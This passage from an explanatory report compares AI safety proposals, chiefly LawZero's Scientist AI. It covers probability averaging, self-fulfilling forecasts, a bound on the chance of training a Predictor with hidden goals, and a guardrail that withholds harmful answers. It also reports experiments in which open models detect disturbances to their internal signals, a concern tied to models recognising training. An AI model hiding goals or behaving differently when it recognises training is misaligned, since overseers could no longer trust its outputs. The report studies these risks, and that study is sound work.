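where x is the available information and y is the statement in question. Suppose a patient's rash has a 60% chance of being a drug allergy and a 40% chance of being a virus. If the doctor stops the drug, the rash has a 90% chance of clearing within a few days if it is an allergy and a 30% chance if it is a virus. The average is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66%. A system that settled on the likelier explanation would have said 90%.

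The average covers only the explanations the Explainer proposes. If the true cause is a rare disease the Explainer never suggests, the answer may be much too confident. Bengio and colleagues argue that with enough computation, the Predictor will almost never be confident where an exact calculation from the same data would not be. But no real system has unlimited computation, and even an exact calculation can give a wrong answer with high confidence when the data are misleading or the starting assumptions are bad. The researchers also specify what the data-sorting program must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it.

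The Predictor's answers can also change what it is trying to predict. Suppose a city has a 40% chance of a power shortage this evening, and publishing a forecast leads people to use less electricity. If every ten points of announced risk lower the real risk by six, the forecast q has to satisfy

q = 0.4 − 0.6q,

which gives 25%. Bengio and colleagues look for consistent answers like this one. Sometimes there are several, as with a warning of a bank run that can cause one, and then separate code chooses between them by written rules.

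### A safety argument about goals

The Predictor's training never rewards it for what happens after people use its answers. Bengio and colleagues think this makes it unlikely to develop hidden goals, and they prove that the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most

C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the argument depends on whether R and C are small. The paper gives reasons to think they are but doesn't measure either.

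The theorem concerns Predictors that would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way over many answers. It would give a hospital no assurance about ordinary errors caused by too little data or computation, which are outside its scope. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) makes the same point about one-off errors.

The design adds a guardrail, which withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the risk of harm too much. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that giving this answer would lead to harm, so the guardrail withholds the answer. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the safe choice and say that other cases need separate analysis. One such case is a program that balances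 a power grid.

### What LawZero had demonstrated by late 2026

Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and had not settled on a final product. Its immediate goal was a guardrail for other companies' models. Later that month, Nvidia donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components of Scientist AI (LawZero, 2026).

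LawZero's research page describes one set of experiments, on existing open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal signals while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models could tell easily, often with perfect accuracy. This is relevant to the concern that a model might recognise when it is being trained, but it does not test whether Scientist AI gives accurate probabilities. The page reports no error rate for a working Scientist AI.

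LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). In an April interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio said the project needed more computing power and engineers. Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would be as sound in practice as in theory, or would arrive in time to matter. Of the four proposals, Scientist AI therefore has the least evidence from use, although it addresses confident error the most directly.

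### Where an error could still get through

Each proposal could fail on Ann's amiodarone in a different way. A neurosymbolic system gives a false all-clear if the LLM mistranslates "held". A scoring table does the same if it has no column for amiodarone, or if a clerk fills that column in wrongly. A guaranteed safe system could come with a proof that no patient on amiodarone receives more than 20 mg of simvastatin, but Ann could still receive 40 mg if the world model wrongly assumed that the drug list was always up to date.

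Scientist AI would record only that the notes describe the drug as held, and would estimate the chance that Ann still takes it. An estimate of 30% would be a good reason to ask her. If the Predictor wrongly estimated 0.1%, probably nobody would ask her.

| Proposal | Where most of the remaining risk lies | How people might find an error |
|---|---|---|
| Neurosymbolic systems | Translation into formal statements | Read the statements back to someone who knows the facts |
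| Interpretable models | The choice and measurement of features | Look for missing columns and recheck the entries |
| Guaranteed safe AI | The specification and the world model | Have experts challenge the assumptions, and monitor the real system |
| Scientist AI | Approximate inference by a neural network | Compare its probabilities with what happens |

In the first three rows, a pharmacist or an engineer can sometimes find the error before anyone is hurt, because the translated fact, the missing column or the false assumption is written down. A wrong probability from the Predictor is harder to recognise. The Explainer's written reasons might help, but no single case can show that 0.1% should have been 30%. Someone would have to find many patients with similar notes and check how many were still taking the drug.
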